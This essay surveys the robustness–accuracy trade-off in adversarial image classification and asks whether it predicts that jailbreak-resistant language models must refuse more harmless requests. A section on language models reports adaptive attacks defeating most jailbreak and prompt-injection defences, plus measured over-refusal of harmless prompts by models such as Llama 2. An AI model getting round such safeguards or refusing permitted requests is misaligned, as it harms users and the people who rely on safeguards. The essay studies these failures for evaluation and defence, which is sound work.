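# The robustness–accuracy trade-off in image classifiers as a precedent for refusals in language models

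## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and three meanings of "trade-off"

The robustness–accuracy trade-off is a finding from computer vision. Image classifiers trained to withstand deliberate tampering with their inputs label untouched images less accurately than classifiers trained in the usual way. This may be a precedent for large language models, which developers want to decline harmful requests even when users disguise them. If making classifiers resistant to attack reduces their accuracy, making chatbots resistant may similarly lead them to refuse more harmless requests. How far that inference holds depends on how "trade-off" and some other terms are defined.

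### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to give a picture a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. In an early paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that a strong classifier gave to a photograph by altering the picture by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record.

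Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the large number of values in a picture. Suppose a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of n numbers. If each number moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A viewer sees only a tiny change in each value, but the change in the score also grows with n, and even a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Deep networks are more than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

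To measure resistance, researchers have to fix what the attacker may do. The perturbation set is the set of all changes an attacker may make to an input. For images the usual choice lets every colour value move by at most ε:

S = { δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i }

The standard setting on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may go up or down by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. This limit is meant to ensure that no allowed change alters what the picture shows, but whether it does is disputed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treated images this close together as visually identical. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objected that changes of this size disturb the picture enough for even simple detectors to catch nearly all of them. *Adversarial Robustness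 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reported that human viewers also mislabelled many of the altered pictures that the most robust network of the time got wrong, which means that some allowed changes leave a picture with no clear right answer.

### Two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give the definitions for a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its answer, so it errs when f(x) and the true label y have opposite signs, that is, when f(x)·y ≤ 0. (A score of exactly zero counts as an error.)

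Clean error: R_nat(f) = Pr[ f(X)·Y ≤ 0 ]

Robust error: R_rob(f) = Pr[ some X′ within ε of X has f(X′)·Y ≤ 0 ]

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has changed them in any allowed way. The attacker may also leave an input unchanged, so no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed its clean accuracy. A model with 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy therefore does not show a trade-off by itself. The trade-off appears when models are compared and the one with higher robust accuracy has lower clean accuracy.

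Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard (in practice, intractable) even for networks with a single layer. Testers instead run attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. If an attack misses a harmful change, the tester counts a vulnerable input as safe. The resulting figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make it much too high.

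### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training on the worst-case changed version of each example instead of the example itself. The form now standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's answer on picture x gets further from the true label y. Mądry and colleagues let the adversary move first:

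min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem, the maximum, is to find the allowed change to a picture that raises the loss most while the network is held fixed. The outer problem, the minimum, is to find weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Training alternates between the two. For each picture in a small batch, the computer searches the perturbation set for the worst change and replaces the original with the changed picture, keeping the original label. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures and repeats the process on the next batch, searching against the updated network.

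If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed change fools the network. This guarantee depends on the inner search finding the worst case, and that search is approximate. The evidence that it is good enough is empirical, as Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual pictures and kept reaching nearly the same loss. The theory behind the outer step is also incomplete. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights at the worst-case picture when the loss is smooth. These networks are not smooth, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

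Network size mattered a great deal. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same label to every image under adversarial training. A larger network on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, and 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy with adversarial training at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy, however. In the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, an earlier and weaker form of it cut the error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%.

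### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Athalye and colleagues require the attacker to build it after the defender has fully specified the defence, with no limit except the agreed perturbation set. They reason that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while the defender has to show that no such attack exists. Testing a defence against a list of old attacks can show only that it stops those attacks, which it may do by accident or by breaking the tools they rely on.

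Robust accuracy has repeatedly turned out to be far lower than reported. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked by making the usual attacks malfunction, and the team got past six of these completely and one partially. Thermometer encoding had reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but scored 0% when re-measured, and PixelDefend fell from 46% to 9%. Zhang and colleagues list five re-measured CIFAR-10 results from that group of papers, ranging from 0% to 15%. The defence at 15% had barely dropped, since its developers had tested it hard and reported 16%. Mądry's form of adversarial training held up, at 47%. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

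Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but attackers kept breaking new defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen later defences, almost all of which came with an adaptive evaluation. Most added no robustness. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

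Comparing many models nonetheless requires a fixed test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public ranking, uses AutoAttack as its standard. To reconcile this with the need for adaptive testing, Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers of a type on which the fixed test is known to work, exclude designs that typically just obstruct it (such as randomised ones), and invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks on any entry. Most of the robust accuracies that researchers quote for image classifiers were measured this way, and they deserve more trust than the figures from 2018.

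### Refusals, jailbreaks and false refusals

A safeguard is anything that makes a language model system decline harmful requests, whether the model's trained refusals or a separate classifier that screens the conversation. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer past a safeguard, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats jailbreaks as the language-model form of adversarial examples. A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, and over-refusal is the tendency to make false refusals. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a defence that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, so both successful jailbreaks and false refusals need to be measured.

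*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the older of the two main tests for false refusals. It has 250 harmless questions whose wording resembles something harmful, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe questions made by small edits to the harmless ones. The unsafe questions help detect models that comply with everything. Human annotators marked each answer as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, meaning a mix of refusing and helping. Of two models from 2023, Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%, while the figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 were 6.4% and 2%.

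By 2024 newer models were answering nearly all of XSTest, and Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. *OR-Bench* contains 80,000 of these prompts, plus 600 toxic ones for contrast. A hard subset of about 1,000 contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so refusal rates on it don't represent rates in everyday use. Cui and colleagues found that prompts sampled at random from ordinary datasets draw very few refusals.

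XSTest and OR-Bench contain no jailbreaks. Their harmless prompts measure something close to clean error on one class of input, using the cases where mistakes are most likely. Robustness has to be measured with attacks, and here the history of image defences seems to be repeating. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warned that research on language models risked the same series of flawed defences and later corrections. They added that evaluation is harder for language models, because automated attacks on text are weak and people still find jailbreaks that the software misses. Rando and colleagues feared another decade without meaningful progress.

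Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) bore out the warning. Adaptive attacks on twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads) succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally reported near-zero attack success. A smaller test, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found that attack success against some defences rose from low rates under fixed attacks to as much as 50% under adaptive ones. Its adaptive trials used only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the exact figure should not be relied on, but the direction matches the larger study. Even a small rise in false refusals is not worth accepting if the safeguard resists only older jailbreaks.

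### Three claims under one word

"Trade-off" can mean a pattern among existing models: robust classifiers have so far been less accurate than ordinary ones. There is good evidence for this pattern, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still listed a "persistent trade-off" among the limitations of adversarial training. But new models can weaken it. The top entry on RobustBench in 2021 had 92.2% clean and 66.6% robust accuracy, better on both counts than Mądry's 2017 network, though its clean accuracy was still below the 95.2% reached with ordinary training. The best-known figure on refusals also describes a pattern among existing models. Across 32 language models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. The models came from different companies with different policies and were not under attack,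 so the correlation cannot show what happens to one model when its developer hardens it.

"Trade-off" can also describe a dial, a single setting that controls how much robustness counts in training while the model design, dataset and training method stay fixed. Varying it traces out a frontier, the best clean accuracy obtainable at each level of robustness. In TRADES, a training method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, raising such a setting from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found the same effect with a different method on two network sizes. A dial is stronger evidence than a pattern because everything else stays fixed, but it leaves open whether more data or a better method would shift the whole frontier outward. On handwritten digits,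 an easier task, the same change in the TRADES setting lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, although the attacker could change each pixel by about three times as much.

The third claim is that no classifier, however large and however much data it has been trained on, can have both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips exactly makes no errors on clean points. But every point lies within ε of a strip with the opposite label, so an attacker can always make this classifier err, and its robust error is 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is wrong half the time, attacked or not, and no classifier has a lower robust error than that. More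 data cannot help, because the first classifier already labels every clean point correctly. However, the attacker in this example can move a point to where its true label is different, which the 8/255 limit is supposed to rule out for pictures. The proof's relevance to pictures therefore depends on whether its assumptions about the data and the perturbation set hold for them.

The pattern and the dial can both be real even if the impossibility is false, and a proof about strips on a line does not by itself establish anything about photographs. The strength of the image result as a precedent for refusals depends on which claim holds. If only the pattern holds, it supports a forecast about the next few safeguards, and a single safeguard that is both robust and permissive would contradict that forecast. If the dial holds, a developer with a fixed model and method should expect more robustness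 to bring more false refusals. That increase may be contingent, meaning that it comes from limits in the data, model, training method or definition and can shrink as these improve. The trade-off is inherent, meaning that it remains with unlimited data, computing power and model size, only if the impossibility holds. Even then, the impossibility would apply to language models only if harmful and harmless requests overlap, within the attacker's reach, in the way the proof requires.

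## How much clean accuracy robust image classifiers lose

In early experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight to ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training the same network with and without it. They used WRN-34-10, a wide residual network; the two numbers in its name give its depth in layers and its width. It labelled 95.29% of clean test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 85.49% after Mądry's adversarial training, a loss of 9.8 points. The loss in Mądry's own run was 7.9 points, so repeating the method can change the figure by about two points. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same switch lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points, from 99.50% to 99.36%.

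The early entries on RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, show a similar trade-off. An ordinary WRN-28-10 had 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Two defences from 2019 had 92.80% and 91.51% clean accuracy but only 29.35% and 34.22% robust accuracy. Mądry's method had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and TRADES had 84.92% and 53.08%. But one later entry, with 88.22% and 52.86%, beat Mądry's network on both, so how much clean accuracy a model lost already depended on the method.

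### Accuracy and robustness without a defence

Accuracy and robustness also pull apart among classifiers that nobody has hardened. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ordinarily trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network they searched for the smallest change that produced a wrong label picked at random. The more accurate the network, the smaller the change it took. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, their fitted line for the largest change to any single value is

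distortion = 0.029 · ln(error) + 0.062

where error is the share of clean pictures that the network mislabels. For AlexNet, a 2012 network with 43.1% error, the line gives a distortion of about 0.038. For NASNet, a 2017 network with 17.3% error, it gives about 0.011.

Su and colleagues fitted this line to the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, so it does not describe every model. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network, was both inaccurate and easy to fool. The type of network mattered more than its size, and within some types the deeper versions were slightly more robust. The strongest attacks succeeded almost every time against nearly all 18 networks, so the networks differed in how fragile they were. None of them had adversarial training, so these differences do not measure how much accuracy it loses.

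In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (ICCV 2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found the same tension within single training runs. Fine-tuning means training a network on a new task after it has learned from a large general dataset. They started from a network pre-trained on 14 million images and applied seven fine-tuning methods to six datasets, which gave 231 models. They attacked the models at intervals during training, as often as every 50 steps at the start, with ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

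Robust accuracy rose with clean accuracy at first, then fell. On Caltech256, which has 256 object classes, clean accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 steps under most methods. Robust accuracy reached about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues propose that the network first adapts its existing general features, and later learns patterns in the new data that predict the label well but that small changes to the image can disrupt.

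The quality of the trade-off depended on the method. BitFit, which adjusts only the constants added at each layer, gave the best trade-off on the two easiest datasets, while Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, gave the best on the three harder ones. Li and colleagues used the sixth dataset to test pictures in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches, with no attacker involved. Accuracy on those pictures roughly followed ordinary accuracy, so the trade-off seems specific to deliberate attacks. None of the models had a defence, so stopping training early could preserve only a little robustness against a weak attack.

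### The gap across 186 models

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary classifier would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies that comparison for 186 RobustBench models in four settings. Three use the limit described earlier on the change to each colour value, written ℓ∞. The fourth uses ℓ2, which limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. CIFAR-100 has pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

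Bunzel compared each robust model's clean accuracy with several baselines from ordinarily trained models. Some came from the public leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collected published results: the best ordinary model, the median one, and the best as of the year the robust model appeared. Another was the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, or with a similar architecture if no such result existed. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in percentage points.

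| Setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Below best ordinary model | Below median ordinary model | Below matched architecture | Below matched architecture, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
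| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The gap varies by baseline because each comparison measures something different. The gap to the best ordinary model is the accuracy given up by a user who could have deployed any classifier, but part of it comes from weaker or older architectures rather than robustness. The gap to the median depends on which models people submitted, and the ImageNet leaderboard ranges from 38.1% to 91.0%. The matched gap comes closest to the accuracy lost through adversarial training itself, and it is the relevant figure for a developer who has to harden an existing model. On ImageNet it is less than half the gap to the best model. Matching by year changes almost nothing, because the best ordinary scores on these leaderboards are several years old.

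Even the matched gap doesn't come from a controlled experiment like Zhang's pair of networks. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, and for ImageNet used those from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data. The older recipes and the extra data probably both make the accuracy loss from robustness look smaller than it is.

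About half of the architecture matches (94 of 184) are proxies, which take their baseline from a related network. For example, the large WRN-70-16 has no published ordinary score on CIFAR-10, so Bunzel used the 95.34% of WRN-40-8. That is probably too low, because WRN-28-10, which is much smaller than WRN-70-16, has a published score of 96.00%. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 matches are.

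On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the proxies overstate the loss. Bunzel puts one WRN-70-16 model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. That baseline must be 95.34%, which is WRN-40-8's score on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An ordinary WRN-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average of 17.47 points is therefore too high. The figure of 13.96 points from exact matches is more reliable, though it rests on only ten models.

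Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines on clean accuracy, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 limit and one by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The paper also describes a third, the most robust ℓ2 model, which beat its baseline by 0.17 points. Both ℓ2 comparisons use proxy baselines, and every ℓ2 model with an exact match was at least 0.84 points less accurate than its baseline. The ImageNet model has an exact match, but a better training recipe for the ordinary network could easily erase its lead. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit, no model beat its baseline. MixedNUTS, which blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came closest, at 0.11 points behind a proxy.

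### Larger perturbations and harder tasks

When the perturbation limit ε grows, an attacker can still make every change allowed at smaller values, so no classifier's robust accuracy can improve. The best clean accuracy achievable at a given level of robust accuracy therefore falls or stays the same. At ε = 0, clean and robust accuracy are equal, so there is no trade-off.

The CIFAR-10 figures fit this pattern, with an average matched gap about four points smaller under the ℓ2 limit than under the ℓ∞ limit. The comparison is imperfect because the two limits differ in kind as well as size. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times what the ℓ2 limit allows. But an ℓ2 attacker may put the whole change into a few pixels, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. However, the ten most robust models in each setting fall almost equally far below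 the best ordinary model, by 5.70 points (ℓ2) and 5.85 points (ℓ∞).

The difficulty of the task has a larger effect. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the CIFAR-10 limit, and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.14 points. CIFAR-100 has the same ε and image size as CIFAR-10, but its average gap among exact matches is 13.96 points, compared with 7.92 for CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its gap of 8.52 points is slightly larger than CIFAR-10's even though its ε is half as large.

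Li and colleagues saw the same thing in fine-tuning. As clean accuracy approached its maximum, robust accuracy held fairly steady on CIFAR-10 but dropped sharply on Caltech256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds. They attribute the drop to classes that lie closer together, which force the network to rely on fine detail that an attacker can easily disturb. The difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 has another possible cause, because CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many examples of each class. The effects of difficulty and scarce data are hard to separate there, and a developer can fix only the scarcity.

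### A narrower gap

Clean accuracy among robust models has risen, though not every year. In Bunzel's data, robust CIFAR-10 models from 2020 averaged 84.56%, 14.9 points below the best ordinary model of the time. Those from 2023 averaged 93.16%, 6.3 points below, and those from 2024 averaged 91.42%. On ImageNet the gap shrank from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. The leaderboard is unreliable as far back as 2018. Its CIFAR-10 gap for that year is only 6.4 points, measured from a "best" ordinary score of 93.57%, which is lower than the 95.29% of Zhang's plain WRN-34-10.

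Among robust models, the most robust are also some of the more accurate. Bunzel's ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.94%, which is 4.56 points below the median ordinary model and 13.06 below the best. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust are 15.13 points below the median ordinary model and 21.21 below the best.

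The entries behind these averages are not all independent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries as of February 2025. Seven of them were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller versions of these two networks, or models built on them.

The highest robust accuracy that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit is 75.28%, for MeanSparse, a component added to a network that has already had adversarial training. RobustBench now lists it at 73.10%, after a stronger attack that takes the added component into account. That is slightly below the 73.71% of the original network, which ranks first and has 93.68% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same correction lowered MeanSparse from 44.78% to 42.25%, also below the original network's 42.66%. MeanSparse's apparent gains came from the fixed test, as did those of many earlier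 defences. The correction does not change the clean-accuracy gaps.

Even so, the top CIFAR-10 model is 6.5 points more accurate than Mądry's network on clean pictures and almost 30 points more accurate under AutoAttack with the same ℓ∞ limit. Much of that gain came from scale. The model trained on 300 million pictures made by image generators, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the paper that introduced it, estimates that matching human robustness this way would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Most of any further gain would have to come from better data and methods.

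Scaling up adversarial training raised both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method that reduces the compute needed to adversarially train very large models. AdvXL trains first on shrunken images with a weak attack, then much more briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. Most of the images came from the web with captions instead of labels, so a separate, fixed language network turned the captions into training targets.

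Wang and colleagues enlarged the network, the dataset and the length of training step by step. Their starting model, trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet images, had 73.0% clean accuracy and 52.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. A larger network trained on the same images for the same time reached 74.8% and 54.7%. Adding a dataset of about 13 million images, without longer training, raised these figures to 75.8% and 56.1%. The final model, an even larger network that also trained on more than a billion web images, reached 83.3% and 68.2%.

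Their largest model has about 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on about 5 billion examples, counting repeats. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The most robust earlier model they compared it with reached 78.9% and 59.6%. Their model also scores higher than every ImageNet entry in Bunzel's sample on both measures.

The AdvXL model's clean accuracy of 83.9% is 1.3 points above that of Bunzel's median ordinary model and 7.1 points below that of the best. Wang and colleagues compared it with earlier robust models, not with an ordinarily trained copy of the same network, so the result does not show how much accuracy that network lost by being trained for robustness. But it shows that a robust classifier can be more accurate than many ordinary ones if it is trained with far more data and computing power. A smaller model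 in the same series had the same clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy, so the last increase in size improved only robustness.

The newest entry in the RobustBench data that Bunzel used dates from 2024, and later work has not changed the overall pattern. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI still cited AdvXL as the example of what scaling adversarial training could do, and noted that measures that raise robustness often lower performance on ordinary inputs.

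*Robust Alignment* (2026) introduced a training method that improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using two modest-sized networks. These gains are relative to earlier forms of adversarial training, so they give little information about the remaining gap to ordinary models. But in one comparison, clean accuracy fell by 1.4% while robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 5%.

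## When the loss is unavoidable

Larger networks, more data and better methods have narrowed the gap between robust and ordinary image classifiers, but several proofs show that nothing could close it for some kinds of data. These proofs assume that the designer knows exactly how the data arise and has unlimited computing power, so neither more examples nor a larger model would help. For such data, no single classifier has both the highest possible clean accuracy and the highest possible robust accuracy, so the most robust classifier must have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary classifier.

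The Bayes classifier has the highest clean accuracy because it gives every input its more likely label. The most robust classifier is harder to find because an attacker can move an input, so the best label at one point depends on the labels the classifier gives to all the points nearby.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built the best-known example, an artificial task with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

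x₁ = y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy + noise

The noise for each feature is drawn separately from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let p be 0.95, so the strong feature x₁ matches the label 95% of the time, and let η be 3/√d. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

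Together, the weak features predict the label better than the strong one does. The average of all d of them is ηy plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, and its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η (0.06 when d = 10,000) can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features is then centred three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy falls to 0.13%. The attacker cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, x₁, because that takes a change of at least 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

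Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier of any kind escapes this choice. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with ε of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19. At 95% clean accuracy, the cap on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. Each additional point of clean accuracy lowers the cap by 19 points, to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 19% at 99% (δ = 0.01).

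The number 19 arises because the strong and weak features disagree about 19 times as often on attacked inputs as on clean ones. In about 95 of 100 attacked inputs, the strong feature is right and the weak features are wrong. In about 5 of 100 clean inputs, the weak features are right and the strong feature is wrong. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, because the attacker has given the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the other label. If a classifier follows the strong feature on some share of these inputs, it gets that share of the 95 right and the same share of the 5 wrong. In the remaining 5 attacked inputs, all the features point to the wrong label. A classifier could get those right only by mislabelling a much more common kind of clean input.

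The proof requires p to be below 1, because if the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy. The loss is also limited in this example. Full robustness reduces clean accuracy from 99.87% to 95%, because the only feature that survives the attack is wrong 5% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues showed that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training would not find the robust solution even with unlimited data. Their result assumes slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d) and p no higher than 0.975. Ordinary training on the full distribution then produces more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces clean and robust accuracy both equal to p.

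Tests on handwritten digits suggest that real classifiers use weak features in a similar way. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight to pixels only slightly related to the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold. When they trained an ordinary classifier on only the more informative pixels, it was robust without adversarial training. Adding the weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

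"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports experiments in which deep networks were trained on datasets of increasing size. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on digits, but reduced it on the full datasets. If the loss came only from a shortage of examples, it should have shrunk as the data grew. But these datasets were small by current standards, and robust classifiers trained on hundreds of millions of images have since recovered much of the loss.

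One objection is that people recognise pictures accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes, so a classifier that does both must be possible. Tsipras and colleagues replied that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a robust network would have to give up the accuracy that those patterns provide. This makes an unavoidable loss of accuracy plausible for pictures, but doesn't prove it.

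### Labels that alternate in strips

In the toy case from Zhang and colleagues, points lie on a line and their labels alternate in strips of width ε. The best clean classifier has a clean error of 0 and a robust error of 1, while one that always answers "positive" has an error of 1/2 on both measures. These are the two ends of a frontier, and the rest of it can be found by pairing up the points.

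Let ε be 0.1. The point 0.05 is negative and the point 0.15 is positive, and they are exactly ε apart, so an attacker can turn either into the other. If a classifier labels both correctly, it makes no clean errors on the pair, but the attacker can fool it on both points. If it gives both the same label, it gets one wrong even without an attack. Either way, its clean and robust errors on the pair add up to at least two. The whole line divides into such pairs, so for every classifier

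clean error + robust error ≥ 1

Each point gained in clean accuracy therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least one point, compared with 19 points in the example with strong and weak features. This ratio depends entirely on the data.

The trade-off also depends on the width of the strips. If each strip were ten times as wide as ε, an attacker could fool the best clean classifier only near the edges, on about a fifth of the points. Giving one strip the same label as its neighbours would remove two edges, each with a vulnerable zone 2ε wide, but the classifier would then mislabel the entire strip. This reduces errors under attack only if the strip is narrower than 4ε. With wider strips, the best clean classifier is also the most robust one, so there is no trade-off, even though an attacker can still fool it on some points.

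### Class overlap within the attacker's reach

In both examples, the attacker can move an input to a point where the other label is the better guess. In the example with narrow strips, the true label at that point is the opposite one. In the example with strong and weak features, the attacked input keeps its true label, but an unattacked input with the same values would nearly always have the other label. When η is 3/√d, an unattacked input with the values of a typical attacked one has the other label with odds of about 3.5 million to one.

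The best clean classifier always gives the more likely label, so it fails at such points. A classifier that resists the attack has to give the less likely label there, so it mislabels more of the clean inputs that fall there. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the classes overlap in this way, either in the data themselves or after the attacker has moved the inputs.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned the pairing argument into a general theorem. Take two equally common classes and match each example from one class with an example from the other. Call a pair confusable if the attacker can change both examples into the same input. With a limit of ε on the distance moved, this means that they lie within 2ε of each other. Whatever label a classifier gives that shared input, it is wrong about one of the two. Suppose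 that the best possible matching makes a share m of each class confusable. Then

lowest possible robust error = m / 2

If 40% of each class can be matched in this way, every classifier has a robust error of at least 20%. With strips of width ε, every example can be matched, so the bound rises to 50%, which is the error of a constant classifier. The theorem uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the lowest total penalty. Here, the penalty is 0 for moving an example onto a confusable one and 1 for any other move. Some classifier always achieves the bound.

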